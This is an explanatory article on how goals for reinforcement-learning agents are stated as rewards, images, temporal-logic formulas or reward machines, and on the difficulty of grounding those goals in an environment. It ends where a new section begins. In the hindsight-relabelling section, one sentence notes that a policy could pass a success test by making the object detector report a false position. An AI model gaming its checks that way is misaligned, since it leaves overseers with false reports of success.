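# Expressive Goals and Grounded Goals: Why Goals Stated in Language or Programs Are Easy to Combine and Hard to Connect to an Environment

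## What it means to state a goal and to connect it to an environment

In artificial intelligence, a goal specification is whatever people give an agent, or use to train it, to define success. It may be a stream of numbers, a photograph of the desired outcome, an English sentence or a few lines of code. Goals stated in sentences or code are easy to combine. People can join two goals with "and", put them in order with "then" or forbid one with "never". But a robot cannot follow the instruction "put the ball in the bin" until some mechanism determines which object in its camera view is the bin and whether the ball has gone into it. Numbers and photographs are much closer to what a robot can measure, although they are hard to combine into new goals. Researchers face this trade-off in robotics, language models and especially reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent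 learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can.

The agent is whatever chooses the actions, such as a robot arm, a character in a simulator, or a program that operates a web browser. The environment is what the agent acts on. Researchers describe an environment by its possible states, the actions open to the agent, and the probability that a given action leads from one state to another. A state is a complete description of the environment at one moment, including details such as the position of a ball and the speed of the arm. The agent usually receives only an observation, such as a camera image, which may not show a vase because the arm is in the way. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its next action.

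A reward function assigns a number to each step, and training pushes the policy towards a high total. The total usually discounts the future by multiplying a reward that arrives t steps from now by γ^t, where γ is a fixed number below 1. A reward function is Markov if it depends only on the latest step (the state, the action and the state that followed). Most reinforcement learning algorithms require a Markov reward function, as Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) note in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*. They define a goal more broadly, splitting the problem into an environment and an "objective specification", which is anything that ranks all the policies available in that environment from better to worse. In principle a sentence or a photograph can do that, so the definition makes it possible to compare very different kinds of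 goals.

The trade-off involves three properties. Expressiveness is the range of goals that a way of writing goals can state. Subramani and colleagues make the comparison exact: one notation is at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. Composition means building a new goal from simpler ones so that its meaning follows from theirs and from the rule that joins them. Grounding is the connection that settles, in a given environment, whether a word, a symbol or a whole goal is satisfied. (The word has other uses. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, separate five of them; the nearest to this one is referential grounding, the tie between a representation and the thing in the world it stands for.)

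A way of stating goals can have any of these properties without the others. A control panel with five hundred buttons, one per household chore, covers a wide range of goals but offers no way to build a new one. A logic that has only "and", "or" and "not", and applies them to the present state, can combine goals without limit but cannot state "never", because "never" concerns the whole history. A pressure plate under the bin is well grounded but can express only about one goal. Theorists often, and reasonably, assume grounding away when they study expressiveness. Subramani and colleagues compare 17 notations, among them a temporal logic whose basic propositions are the environment's own transitions: this action, in this state, led to that one. Each such proposition is true or false by definition, whereas a robot's builder has to find a way to tell whether a proposition is true.

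### One goal written four ways

A robot in a room with a red ball, a bin and a vase might be given the goal "put the red ball in the bin and never touch the vase". Whatever form the goal takes, the robot needs a way to find a good policy, by training or by planning. What else it needs depends on the form.

Written as a reward function, the goal might give +1 on the step when the ball comes to rest in the bin and -10 on every step when the robot touches the vase. This is nearly enough in a simulator, because the code can look up the ball's coordinates. In a real room, someone has to supply a way to detect each event, perhaps a scale under the bin and a tilt sensor in the vase, or a person who watches and presses a button. The agent then receives the reward as a number and doesn't have to interpret the goal.

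Someone also has to choose the size of the penalty for touching the vase relative to the reward for getting the ball home, and "never" then becomes a penalty that the reward can outweigh. Suppose the reward is 1 and the penalty is 10. A quick route always gets the ball home but has a 5% chance of one touch, while a careful route never touches the vase and succeeds 40% of the time. Without discounting, the quick route is worth 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 and the careful one 0.4, so an agent that maximises reward takes the quick one. With a penalty of 100, the agent takes the careful route, but only if the quick route's chance of a touch is above 0.6%.

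The goal can be given as a target image, a photograph of the room with the ball in the bin and the vase on its shelf. The robot's camera produces the same type of image, so the two can be compared directly. But the photograph doesn't include a rule for comparing them. A moved chair changes thousands of pixels, far more than a missing ball does. The same gap appears in the formal set-up for goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, where the agent receives the goal as an extra input. In the version in the lecture slides *core GCRL*, the problem includes a reward function that depends on the goal, and the experimenter often defines that function.

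The vase is a bigger problem, because a vase that the robot knocked over and put back looks the same as one it never touched. The photograph therefore leaves out half of the goal. The photograph also shows the ball in one corner of the bin, although any corner would do. It is unclear, too, whether matching two pictures connects the goal to the room or only to the camera's view of it.

The sentence covers all of this in twelve words, but the words don't determine which object is "the red ball" if there is an orange one nearby, whether a ball balanced on the rim is "in" the bin, or whether a trailing cable that brushes the vase counts as touching it. A programmer can write rules for such cases by hand, or a trained model can classify them from images. SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd developed at MIT in 1968, used handwritten rules to carry out English commands in a virtual world of blocks, cones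 and balls. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, Winograd's code tied words such as "red" and "block" to features of the virtual objects, and used axioms (no two blocks can be in the same place) to rule out impossible readings. This worked because Winograd had also created the virtual world.

A short program for the same goal could look like this:

```
(and (eventually (in red_ball bin))
     (always (not (touching robot vase))))
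```

Here "and", "not", "eventually" and "always" have exact rules, so a computer can run the program over a finished record of what happened and return yes or no. The exact rules also make mistakes easier to see. A ball that drops into the bin and bounces straight out satisfies the first line, which is probably not what the programmer meant. Adding a condition that the ball has stopped moving would fix this. The program still needs a labelling function, which is code or a trained model that reports for each state whether `in` and `touching` hold. On a physical robot, whoever supplies that function has to answer the same questions about rims and cables that the sentence left open.

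### The form of a goal and the behaviour it calls for

Two goals can be written differently and still call for the same behaviour. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) borrow the distinction linguists make between syntax, which covers the form of an expression and the rules for combining its parts, and semantics, which covers what the expression means. An active sentence and its passive counterpart, for example, differ in syntax but describe the same event. Abel and Ho work mainly with the proposal that a goal's meaning is a preference ordering over policies, which ranks ways of behaving.

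On this view, a reward is a piece of syntax, and a reward of 7 has no meaning on its own. Doubling every reward in the vase example, to plus 2 and minus 20, leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, so the goal is unchanged too. The expressiveness of a notation then depends on which rankings it can represent, and Markov rewards cannot represent every ranking.

The distinction also shows that goals have to be combined before the agent works out how to act. In Abel and Ho's example, a rat's goal in one situation is to reach a big piece of cheese and a small blue piece, and in another it is to reach the big piece and a small pink one. Averaging the best paths for the two goals may send the rat straight to the big piece, past both small ones. If the goals are combined first, the best path collects all three pieces. The room with the vase is a cruder example. Standing still is a good policy for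 "never touch the vase", but averaging it with driving past the vase to the bin produces a policy of driving past the vase slowly. A combination of behaviours that are each rational for one goal need not be rational for both, which is a large part of why it matters whether the goals themselves can be combined.

Goals combine with knowledge as well as with each other. A runner who wants to avoid injury and learns that regular stretching helps will start to stretch. Psychologists use this to test whether an animal has a goal. They move the water in a maze, and if a rat with little training stops going to the old spot, they take that as evidence of a goal rather than a habit. Similarly, an artificial agent would pass the test if it were told that somebody had moved the vase and changed its route without retraining. An agent given a bare reward signal has no obvious way to use this information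 unless it also has a model of the room.

Abel and Ho rate eleven goal languages in a table by what the syntax makes easy, such as efficient computation, and by what the language can express. They do not rate grounding, and their purpose does not require it. But ranking policies requires that someone can already tell which ones touch the vase. A goal can have clear semantics in their sense even when a robot has no way to check it.

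### What each kind of goal gains and gives up

In the workshop paper *Toward Complex and Structured Goals in Reinforcement Learning*, Davidson and Gureckis (2024) include grounding in their comparison of goal representations. They find the traditional view that every goal comes down to maximising future reward parsimonious but insufficient, both for people who specify goals to machines and for "autotelic" agents, which propose their own tasks in order to explore and learn. Their slides on the same subject, *Goals in RL*, list abstraction, temporal extension, compositionality and grounding as four things a representation of goals should offer. Abstraction may concern the whole goal ("act safely") or a part of it ("any ball"), and temporal extension is the capacity to cover what happens over time and not just at the end. Davidson and Gureckis then judge four kinds of representation: reward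 functions, observations such as images, language, and programs.

| Kind of goal | Abstract parts | Composition | Grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward functions | Possible, with effort in designing the reward | Mathematical, not semantic | Easier |
| Observations | Need an embedding that captures the abstraction | Hard for general properties | Easier |
| Language | Natural | Inherent | Hard |
| Programs | Easy for whatever the grammar defines | By default, through the grammar | More complex than for rewards or observations |

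They conclude that the common approaches without language make grounding easier but do worse on the other three, while language and programs bring those benefits and make grounding more complicated.

Rewards compose mathematically but not semantically. The sum of two reward functions is always another reward function, but it does not necessarily mean "and". If an agent gets 1 point for putting the ball in the bin and 1 point for watering the plant, it can earn half of the available reward by only watering the plant, even though it has not done both. In language and programs, "and", "or" and "not" each have a fixed effect on meaning.

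Pictures are the least suited to expressing goals that unfold over time, because a picture shows only one moment. A program can specify a sequence of events. In Davidson and Gureckis's slides, a program for throwing a ball into a bin requires that the agent at some point holds the ball, that the ball is then in motion and out of the agent's hands, and that it finally lies still inside the bin. A photograph of the end result would not show whether the agent threw the ball or carefully placed it there. Davidson and Gureckis leave open how goals that extend over time fit with the assumption that only the latest step matters.

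These ratings are judgements, and the slides cite little experimental evidence for the difficulty with language, all of it now old. SuccessVQA, a 2023 system for judging success from images, did little better than chance on goals it had not been trained on. Agents that Hill and colleagues trained in 2019 could handle instructions about new objects but not new negations, whereas a 2022 method by Leon and colleagues, built on temporal logic, did handle negation. All three predate the current generation of models, so they are weak evidence of how large the gap is today, but they illustrate how the gap arises. English speakers can negate any instruction, but learning what "pick up the ball" looks like does not teach a network what to do when told not to pick it up.

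Davidson and Gureckis favour stating goals as programs, and a later paper shows the benefits more clearly. For *Goals as reward-producing programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025) asked people to invent single-player games in a simulated child's bedroom and collected 98 of them. The researchers translated each game by hand into a small programming language with predicates such as `in`, `on` and `agent_holds`. The programs run on a record of states and actions and return a score. The five most common structures in the games made up 47.5% of all occurrences, while 63 of the 126 distinct structures appeared only once. People seem to build unusual new goals largely from common parts, and a grammar is better suited to this than a photograph.

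The grounding in that study came from the simulator, whose records contain the full state, so nobody had to work out from camera images whether a ball was in a bin. Davidson and colleagues also note that it is not obvious how to turn some goals, such as "I want to do well in school", into well-formed programs, and that two listeners may interpret the same sentence differently. They suggest that a sentence might correspond to a probability distribution over programs rather than a single program. This would represent uncertainty about what the speaker meant, but it would not supply the predicates the programs need.

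The difficulty is much older than reinforcement learning with images or language. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asked how the symbols in a formal system could mean something to the system itself and not only to the people who read them. He compared the problem to learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where each entry leads only to more symbols. Harnad proposed starting from perception. A system first learns to pick out horses and stripes from sensory input and attaches names to them. It can then define "zebra" as "horse" and "stripes", and the new word inherits its grounding from the old ones, so that someone who has never seen a zebra could recognise one. He assigned perception to neural networks and combination to symbols, because he thought that pure symbol systems lack a connection to their referents and pure networks lack composition.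 Davidson and Gureckis find a similar split among goals. Harnad was concerned with models of the mind, and he limited his claim in a footnote. If a machine performs well with symbols alone, he wrote, there is no reason to demand that they have intrinsic meaning, though he thought that robotics and machine vision might perform better with grounded ones. The robot in the room only has to perform well, so "vase" does not have to mean anything to it, provided that it can tell reliably from its sensor data when it is about to touch one.

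## Goals given as rewards, target states or images

A goal in the same form as a robot's measurements needs no interpretation. A target position for the ball is three numbers, and so is the ball's current position, so the robot can check whether it has succeeded by subtracting one from the other. Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning uses this to train one policy for many targets. The policy takes the current state and the target as input and returns an action. If a new target resembles those from training, the policy may reach it without further training.

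### Training towards a target

Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck and lift a box to a chosen point. The goal g was a point in space, and the test for success was

f_g(s) = 1 if |g − s_object| ≤ ε, and 0 otherwise,

where s_object is the object's position in state s and ε is a fixed tolerance. The reward was −1 on every step that failed the test and 0 on a step that passed. This spares the designer any further work on the reward, but at first it is a nearly useless signal. An untrained arm almost never gets the puck to the target, so almost every attempt yields the same string of −1s, and nothing in it separates a near miss from a wild one.

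Their remedy was hindsight relabelling. A hockey player who misses the net on the right has learned how to score in a net that stands further to the right. The algorithm does the same with stored attempts:

1. Choose a target, run the policy towards it and store every step.
2. Compute the reward of each step for that target, which is usually −1 throughout.
3. Look up where the object ended up, and store the same steps again with that position as the target. The last step now counts as a success.
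4. Train the policy on a random mixture of both copies.

The second copy is valid data because the target influences which actions the policy chooses but not how the environment responds to them. The learning algorithm must be "off-policy", meaning that it can learn from actions chosen for another purpose. Andrychowicz and colleagues tested the idea on a string of bits, where each action flips one bit and the target is some other string. Their agent managed strings of up to 13 bits without relabelling and 50 bits with it. There are more than a quadrillion possible 50-bit strings.

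Relabelling requires a function that returns, for any state, a goal that the state satisfies. This is trivial when goals are positions, but when they are sentences, a person or a model would have to look at each failed attempt and describe truthfully what it achieved.

The simulator supplied the box's position. On a real table, a camera and detector supply it, so the test is only as reliable as they are. A policy can pass the test by making them report the wrong position.

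### What a picture adds and what it leaves out

If the goal is a camera image, the robot does not need the detector, and any frame from a failed attempt can serve as a new goal. The hard part is then comparing images. Islam, Zang and colleagues (2022), in *Discrete Compositional Representations as an Abstraction for Goal Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, note that goals defined in noisy, high-dimensional sensory input make it hard to train an agent and to generalise to new goals. They compress each goal into a combination of discrete codes, which makes the goal coarser.

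*Dynamic Object Masks as Goal Representations for Visual Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) replaces the goal photograph with a mask, a two-tone image in which only the target object's pixels are active. Changes elsewhere in the scene, such as a moved chair, no longer affect the goal. In the paper, the mask comes from the object's known position, a pretrained object detector or a colour filter, so connecting the goal to the environment requires a separate detection step that a raw image did not seem to need.

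Neither change makes pictures much more expressive. Suppose the room has two bins at opposite walls and the ball can go in either. A target point with a tolerance accepts a sphere of positions, and a sphere wide enough to cover both bins also covers the floor between them. "Not on the shelf" is even harder to express, because every photograph of a ball shows it in a specific place. "Never" can't be expressed because the test f_g checks only one state, so it would miss that the vase had left its shelf if it was back by then.

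Programmers can extend this method to more abstract goals. In Andrychowicz and colleagues' set-up, a goal may specify only some properties of the state, such as the x coordinate. A programmer could also supply a photograph of each bin and accept a match with either. In both cases the abstraction is in the programmer's rule, and the target only supplies the values. Rules that check one state at a time can express any combination of "or" and "not", but they still can't express "never".

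Pictures remain useful for showing physical details that an instruction leaves out. The instruction "open the fridge door" doesn't specify how the arm should grasp the handle, but a picture can show it. *π0.7* (2026), a general-purpose robot model, therefore receives instructions along with generated images of what each camera should see in the near future.

Goal images can contribute less than they seem to when a system also receives a language instruction. In *Goal Images Are Control Targets* (2026), a robot policy succeeded 36.2% of the time with only the true goal image and 50.1% of the time with both the image and the instruction. When the researchers replaced the true image with the output of nine image generators, success rates across the nine differed by 20.0 points without the instruction and by only 4.0 points with it. They concluded that the policy largely ignored the image when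 it had a correct instruction, so a good score from a system that receives both is weak evidence that the image is good.

### Averaging behaviours and adding rewards

Averaging two trained policies fails to produce a policy for their joint goal, as it did for the rat in Abel and Ho's example. If the blue piece of cheese lies a metre to the left of the direct route to the big one and the pink piece a metre to the right, the average of the two best paths follows the direct route and misses both small pieces by a metre.

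Adding the rewards together before training avoids that mistake but can lead the agent to choose a policy that never completes both jobs. In the earlier example, the agent gets one point for putting the ball in the bin and one for watering the plant. Suppose one policy always waters the plant but never puts the ball in the bin, while another completes both jobs 40% of the time and neither otherwise. The total reward averages 1 under the first policy and 0.8 under the second, so an agent that maximises it chooses the first.

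A large enough bonus for finishing both jobs would fix this, because it expresses the "and" that adding the rewards does not. But a Markov reward can include this bonus only if the latest step shows that both jobs are done. Wet soil and a ball in the bin show that, whereas many other goals depend on events that leave no trace in the state.

### Good policies that no Markov reward can single out

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that, in some environments, no Markov reward function can express certain tasks. They treat a task as a set of acceptable policies, where a policy assigns one action to each state. A reward function expresses the task if the acceptable policies, and no others, have the highest value from the starting state. In a looser version, the acceptable policies may differ in value as long as each has a higher value than every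 unacceptable one.

An example with two states and two actions is enough to prove this. A conveyor carries a robot back and forth between room 0 and room 1, whatever the robot does. Each room has a red and a blue button, and the robot presses one of them on every visit. The acceptable policies are the two that press different colours in the two rooms.

Let d₀ and d₁ be the discounted number of visits to each room. The conveyor ignores the buttons, so these numbers are the same for all four policies. If r₀ and r₁ are the rewards for pressing a button in each room, the policy that presses red in room 0 and blue in room 1 has the value

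V(red, blue) = d₀ r₀(red) + d₁ r₁(blue),

and the other three policies have values of the same form. Adding up the two acceptable ones gives

V(red, blue) + V(blue, red) = d₀ [r₀(red) + r₀(blue)] + d₁ [r₁(red) + r₁(blue)] = V(red, red) + V(blue, blue).

For both acceptable policies to beat both unacceptable ones, the left side would have to be larger than the right. But the two sides are equal whatever the rewards are, so no Markov reward works, even under the looser definition.

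The conveyor is used only to keep the algebra short. According to Abel and colleagues, this task is inexpressible for every choice of transitions and every discount. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives a short general argument for why such tasks are inexpressible. If two policies are optimal, so is any policy that copies one in some states and the other elsewhere. A robot on a grid with the task "always go in the same direction" has four acceptable policies, one per direction. Any reward that makes all four optimal also makes it optimal to go left in one square and up in the next.

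*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that a reward can always express one particular policy, by giving +1 for the action that the policy would take and −1 for any other. A designer with no preference between the two acceptable button policies could therefore reward red in room 0 and blue in room 1. This can fail when the environment changes. If the red button in room 0 breaks, the robot has to press blue there, and it will still press blue in room 1 because the reward favors it. The result is an unacceptable policy, although the other acceptable policy was available. Abel and colleagues prove a related result, that even if a task can be expressed by a reward function in each of several environments, there may be no single reward function that expresses it in all of them.

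Abel and colleagues also sampled random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting some of the sets were inexpressible, and the share grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. This is weak evidence about how often real designers run into the problem, because random sets are not tasks that anyone wanted done. Designers can check for the problem in a known finite environment with Abel and colleagues' polynomial-time algorithm, which either returns a suitable reward function or reports that none exists.

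Memory removes the obstacle in the button example. If the state records the colour of the last button, a reward of +1 for switching colours ranks the four policies correctly. Subramani and colleagues show that reward machines (automata that track progress and output rewards) and linear temporal logic can also rank them correctly.

### Which goals do fit a Markov reward

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly what a goal must be like for a Markov reward to capture it. They treat a goal as a preference between probability distributions over histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions, and they let the discount vary from step to step. Under these assumptions a suitable reward exists if and only if the preference meets five conditions. Four are the axioms of rational choice due to von Neumann and Morgenstern:

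- Completeness: the preference ranks any two options, if only as equally good.
- Transitivity: it contains no cycles.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

Under the fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference, putting the same step t in front of two histories must multiply the difference in their value by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1, so the difference can shrink but cannot change sign. The button task breaks this rule because blue is the better choice in room 1 after red in room 0, but the worse choice after blue in room 0.

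Continuity rules out a strict "never". Someone who means "never touch the vase" prefers a ball in the bin and an untouched vase (A) to a room in which nothing happens (B), but rejects any gamble with the slightest chance of a touched vase (C). No gamble between A and C is therefore exactly as good as B. A reward function always has a break-even point, as in the choice between the quick and the careful route, and no finite penalty moves that point to a zero chance of a touch. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that a designer who uses a reward function also gives up goals whose parts are incomparable or have no common measure.

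### A setting where "and", "or" and "not" work

There is a restricted setting in which goals given as rewards do combine logically, and the agent can act on the combination without more training. Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2020), in *A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning*, consider tasks that end when the agent reaches one of a fixed list of end states. All the tasks share one environment, in which each action has a predictable result. Their rewards differ only at the end states, and each end state pays one of two amounts, high or low. The rules are then:

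| New task | Reward at each end state |
|---|---|
| A or B | max(r_A, r_B) |
| A and B | min(r_A, r_B) |
| not A | (high + low) − r_A |

If 1 means high and 0 means low, these are the ordinary truth tables. Earlier work had approximated "and" by averaging the two rewards, which gives a reward of 0.5 for an end state that satisfies only one of the two tasks.

The agent also needs to know how to act on the new reward. Ordinary value functions, which estimate the total reward still to come, are not enough because they reflect only the best end state for the current task, typically the nearest. An agent that has learned "get something red" beside a red key and "get a ball" beside a blue ball may have learned nothing about the red ball across the room. Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore have the agent learn a separate value for each end state g, with a large penalty for finishing anywhere else.

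The best way to reach g is now the same in every task, and its value is c + r, where c is the reward collected on the way and r is the final reward. Since min(c + r_A, c + r_B) = c + min(r_A, r_B), the rule for rewards also applies to values, and the same holds for the other two rules. In a grid of four rooms, an agent that had learned "reach a top room" and "reach a left room" could immediately solve all 16 combinations, including "top or left but not both". This is consistent with the button example, because "different" related choices made in two states there, while here it only selects places to stop.

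Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof (2026) show in *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra* that every composition amounts to a union, intersection or complement of sets of end states. Two learned value functions are enough, one for a task in which every end state gives the high reward and one for a task in which none does. The algebra can therefore express any choice of end states and nothing else. "Not a left room" means that the agent must stop somewhere else, though it may cross left rooms to get there, and the algebra cannot express "never touch the vase on the way". *Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2023) likewise describes the algebra as a tool for shortest-path problems.

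The max rule can also fail when actions have unpredictable results. Suppose one action leads to A with a probability of 0.6 and otherwise to a useless end state, a second does the same for B, and a third leads to A or B with equal chances. The third action always satisfies "A or B", but the max rule does not choose it, because the rule scores A and B separately and the third action is worse than the first for reaching A and worse than the second for reaching B. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof prove that in the worst case every non-empty set of end states has its own best action. With n end states there are 2ⁿ − 1 such sets, so a small set of learned values would not cover them all. In their grid experiments, though, composed policies stayed close to the optimum when the agent rarely slipped, and fell further behind as slips became more common.

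Cohen, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2025) connected the algebra to English in *Compositional Instruction Following with Language Models and Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent moves through BabyAI, a grid world, and picks up one of 18 kinds of object, each combining one of three shapes with one of six colours. It faces 162 instructions, such as picking up a red object that is not a ball. It first learns nine value functions, one for each shape and each colour. GPT-4 then proposes ten Boolean expressions for an instruction, written in numbered symbols, without being told which shape or colour each symbol stands for. The system tries each expression 100 times and keeps those that succeed in at least 92% of the runs as examples for later prompts.

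The compositional agent reached a success rate of 92%, the same as an agent that had the correct expressions from the start. A single network that learned from instructions and images together reached about 80%. Both had 21 million steps in the environment, and the compositional agent used 19 million of them to learn its value functions before it saw any instructions. In a second experiment, the compositional agent trained on half of the instructions and did about as well on the other half, whereas the single network did clearly worse on instructions it had not seen. With GPT-3.5 as its language model instead of GPT-4, the compositional agent did not beat the single network.

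So composition helped, at least for instructions with this structure. The result is weaker evidence about grounding, because the designers' reward rules fixed in advance which of the 18 kinds counted as red or as a ball, and the system built its nine value functions from those rules. GPT-4 had to discover which symbol went with which word, but a simulator could check every attempt. All 162 instructions also concern which object the agent should pick up, and none contains a "never" or a "first this, then that".

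## Goals written as formulas, automata or programs

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977, can express both "never" and "first this, then that". Its formulas are built from propositions, which are yes-or-no facts about a single moment. For the robot in the room, two useful propositions are `in` (the ball is in the bin) and `touch` (the robot is touching the vase). A record of what happened is a sequence of sets σ₀, σ₁, σ₂, …, where σₜ contains the propositions true at step t. Many of these sets are empty.

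The logic needs only "not", "and" and two temporal operators, which *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2025) lists as "next" and "until":

- X φ ("next φ") is true at step t if φ is true at step t + 1.
- φ U ψ ("φ until ψ") is true at step t if ψ is true then or at some later step, and φ is true at every step before that.

"Eventually φ", or F φ, is short for "true U φ". "Always φ", or G φ, is short for ¬F¬φ, meaning that φ never fails from now on. These are enough for the robot's goal and several variations on it:

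| Goal in English | Formula |
|---|---|
| Put the ball in the bin and never touch the vase | `F in ∧ G ¬touch` |
| Don't touch the vase until the ball is in the bin | `¬touch U in` |
| Never touch the vase unless the alarm is ringing | `G (touch → alarm)` |
| Get the ball into the bin for good | `F G in` |
| Scan the ball, and after that put it in the bin | `F (scan ∧ X F in)` |

A ball that drops in and bounces out satisfies `F in` but not `F G in`, so writing the goal as `F G in` would fix the mistake in the earlier program.

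Formulas are exact but easy to misread. *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026) explains the example `F(A ∧ X(F(B ∧ X(F(C))))) ∧ G(¬D)` as an instruction to loop around A, B and C in sequence without reaching a dangerous state D. But a single pass through A, B and C satisfies the formula. To require a loop, the sequence needs "always eventually" (`G F`) in front of it.

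Standard LTL describes infinite sequences, which makes some goals impossible to confirm. A single touch refutes `G ¬touch`, but no finite record can prove it, since the robot might still touch the vase later. Many researchers therefore use a version for finite records, in which "always" means "until the record ends". *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) relies on the standard result that a computer can translate any formula in this version into a finite automaton. The automaton has a fixed number of states, reads the record one step at a time, and ends in an accepting or a rejecting state.

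A formula is true or false of one record, but a policy can produce many different records, so the usual way to score a policy, as in *SpecRLBench* (2026), is by the probability that it satisfies the formula. The designer then doesn't have to choose a penalty for touching the vase, but can't adjust one either. In the earlier example, the quick route (with its 5% chance of a touch) satisfies `F in ∧ G ¬touch` with probability 0.95 and the careful one with probability 0.40, so an agent that maximises this probability takes the quick route. Touching the vase lowers the score exactly as much as failing to deliver the ball. A designer who cares more about the vase has to specify that separately, for example by setting a limit on the chance of a touch.

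### Running a reward machine by hand

A reward machine is an automaton that also pays out rewards. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define its simple form as a tuple ⟨U, u₀, F, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩:

- U is a finite set of machine states, and the machine starts in u₀.
- F is a set of terminal states, which end the task (it has nothing to do with the operator F).
- δᵤ(u, σ) gives the next machine state, where u is the current one and σ is the set of propositions that are true at this step.
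- δᵣ(u, σ) gives the reward for the step.

In their general form, δᵣ depends only on u and returns a whole reward function, which then assigns a number to the step.

Suppose the robot must show the ball to a scanner, then put it in the bin, without touching the vase along the way. The scanner leaves no mark on the ball, so the state of the room doesn't show whether the robot has done the first part. Two working states, u₀ for "not yet scanned" and u₁ for "scanned", supply the missing memory:

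| Current state | True propositions | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | `touch` | failed | 0 |
| u₀ | `scan` but not `touch` | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀ | anything else | u₀ | 0 |
| u₁ | `touch` | failed | 0 |
| u₁ | `in` but not `touch` | done | 1 |
| u₁ | anything else | u₁ | 0 |

Here is a run in which the robot starts badly:

| Step | What happens | σ | Machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
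| 1 | The robot picks up the ball | { } | u₀ → u₀ | 0 |
| 2 | It drops the ball in the bin | {`in`} | u₀ → u₀ | 0 |
| 3 | It takes the ball out again | { } | u₀ → u₀ | 0 |
| 4 | It holds the ball under the scanner | {`scan`} | u₀ → u₁ | 0 |
| 5 | It carries the ball back | { } | u₁ → u₁ | 0 |
| 6 | It drops the ball in the bin | {`in`} | u₁ → done | 1 |

Steps 2 and 6 look the same in the room, but only step 6 earns a reward, so the reward can't be Markov in the room's state alone. It is Markov in the room's state and the machine's state together. Toro Icarte and colleagues therefore give the policy both, and any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can then train it.

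An agent that has access to the machine can also learn faster. After each action, it can work out what the machine would have done from each machine state and learn from all the results. The drop at step 2 earned nothing, but it would have earned 1 from u₁, so the robot learns how to finish the task before it has ever scanned a ball. This resembles hindsight relabelling, except that the agent changes the machine state and keeps the goal. Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that the method still finds an optimal policy if the agent stores its estimates in a table and keeps trying every action in every situation.

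They also tried training a separate policy for each move between machine states, which is often fast but can settle on a worse solution. In their example, an agent has to fetch coffee and take it to an office. The policy for fetching coffee sends the agent to the nearest coffee station, even when a more distant one would make the whole trip shorter. As with the rat and the cheese, the goal is easy to split into parts, but combining the best behaviour for each part doesn't produce the best behaviour overall.

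Reward machines can express loops, conditions, sequences and prohibitions, and a machine with one state can express any Markov reward. But they can't count without limit. A machine can check that the robot has put three balls in each of two bins, but not that it has put the same number in both when that number could be anything. Reward machines also need many more states when tasks can be done in any order. The machine for fetching coffee and mail in either order needs four working states, one for each combination of errands already done. With ten errands, the same design would need 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

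### The labelling function

The two-state machine's only input from the room is σ, which the labelling function L produces, so nothing in the machine depends on what a vase looks like or where the bin stands. In most papers, L takes a state and returns the set of propositions that are true in it, written L: S → 2^AP, where AP is the set of all propositions. Toro Icarte and colleagues define L over the whole latest step (state, action and next state), so it can also detect events such as "the robot has just let go". *Temporal Logic Guided Universal Task Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes L as a set of event detectors.

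This separation makes formal goals portable. If the robot moves to another room, the machine can stay the same as long as somebody supplies an L for the new room. The separation also limits formal goals, because no formula can distinguish two states that L labels identically. Without a proposition for "cracked", for example, the designer cannot write a formula that forbids putting a cracked vase back on its shelf.

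*SpecRLBench* notes that researchers working on formal goals typically assume that L is already available. *Do It for HER* (2026) finds that earlier work on logic-based goals treats L as a black box that somebody must build separately. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) reports that nearly all deep reinforcement learning methods based on formal languages use an L written by hand from the simulator's internals. In Toro Icarte and colleagues' office environment, for example, L is a map lookup in which the agent has coffee if it has stepped on a square marked with a coffee symbol.

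This is reasonable in a simulator, where `touch` takes only a line or two of code. In a real room, someone has to build or train a detector for each proposition, and the detector may make mistakes. Li and colleagues compare an agent whose propositions aren't connected to its environment to an employee whose boss says to get the "dax" and throw away the "blick". The employee knows the order of the two jobs but can't do either without knowing what the words refer to.

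The robot needs L while it acts, and whoever scores the robot needs L too. In the example above, the robot is holding the ball at both step 1 and step 5, but it should head for the scanner at step 1 and for the bin at step 5. The two steps differ in the machine state, which the robot can track only by running L at every step. Without a reliable L, the policy has to work from the whole history of what the robot has seen and done.

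A hand-written L can also hinder hindsight relabelling, which works best when goals have the same form as states. *Do It for HER* points out that formulas and automata usually lack this shared form or leave it implicit in L. If the goal is a point, a puck that stops 10 cm away is a nearer miss than one that stops 2 metres away, but if the goal is a proposition, L returns the same empty set for both.

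### How many goals a few propositions give

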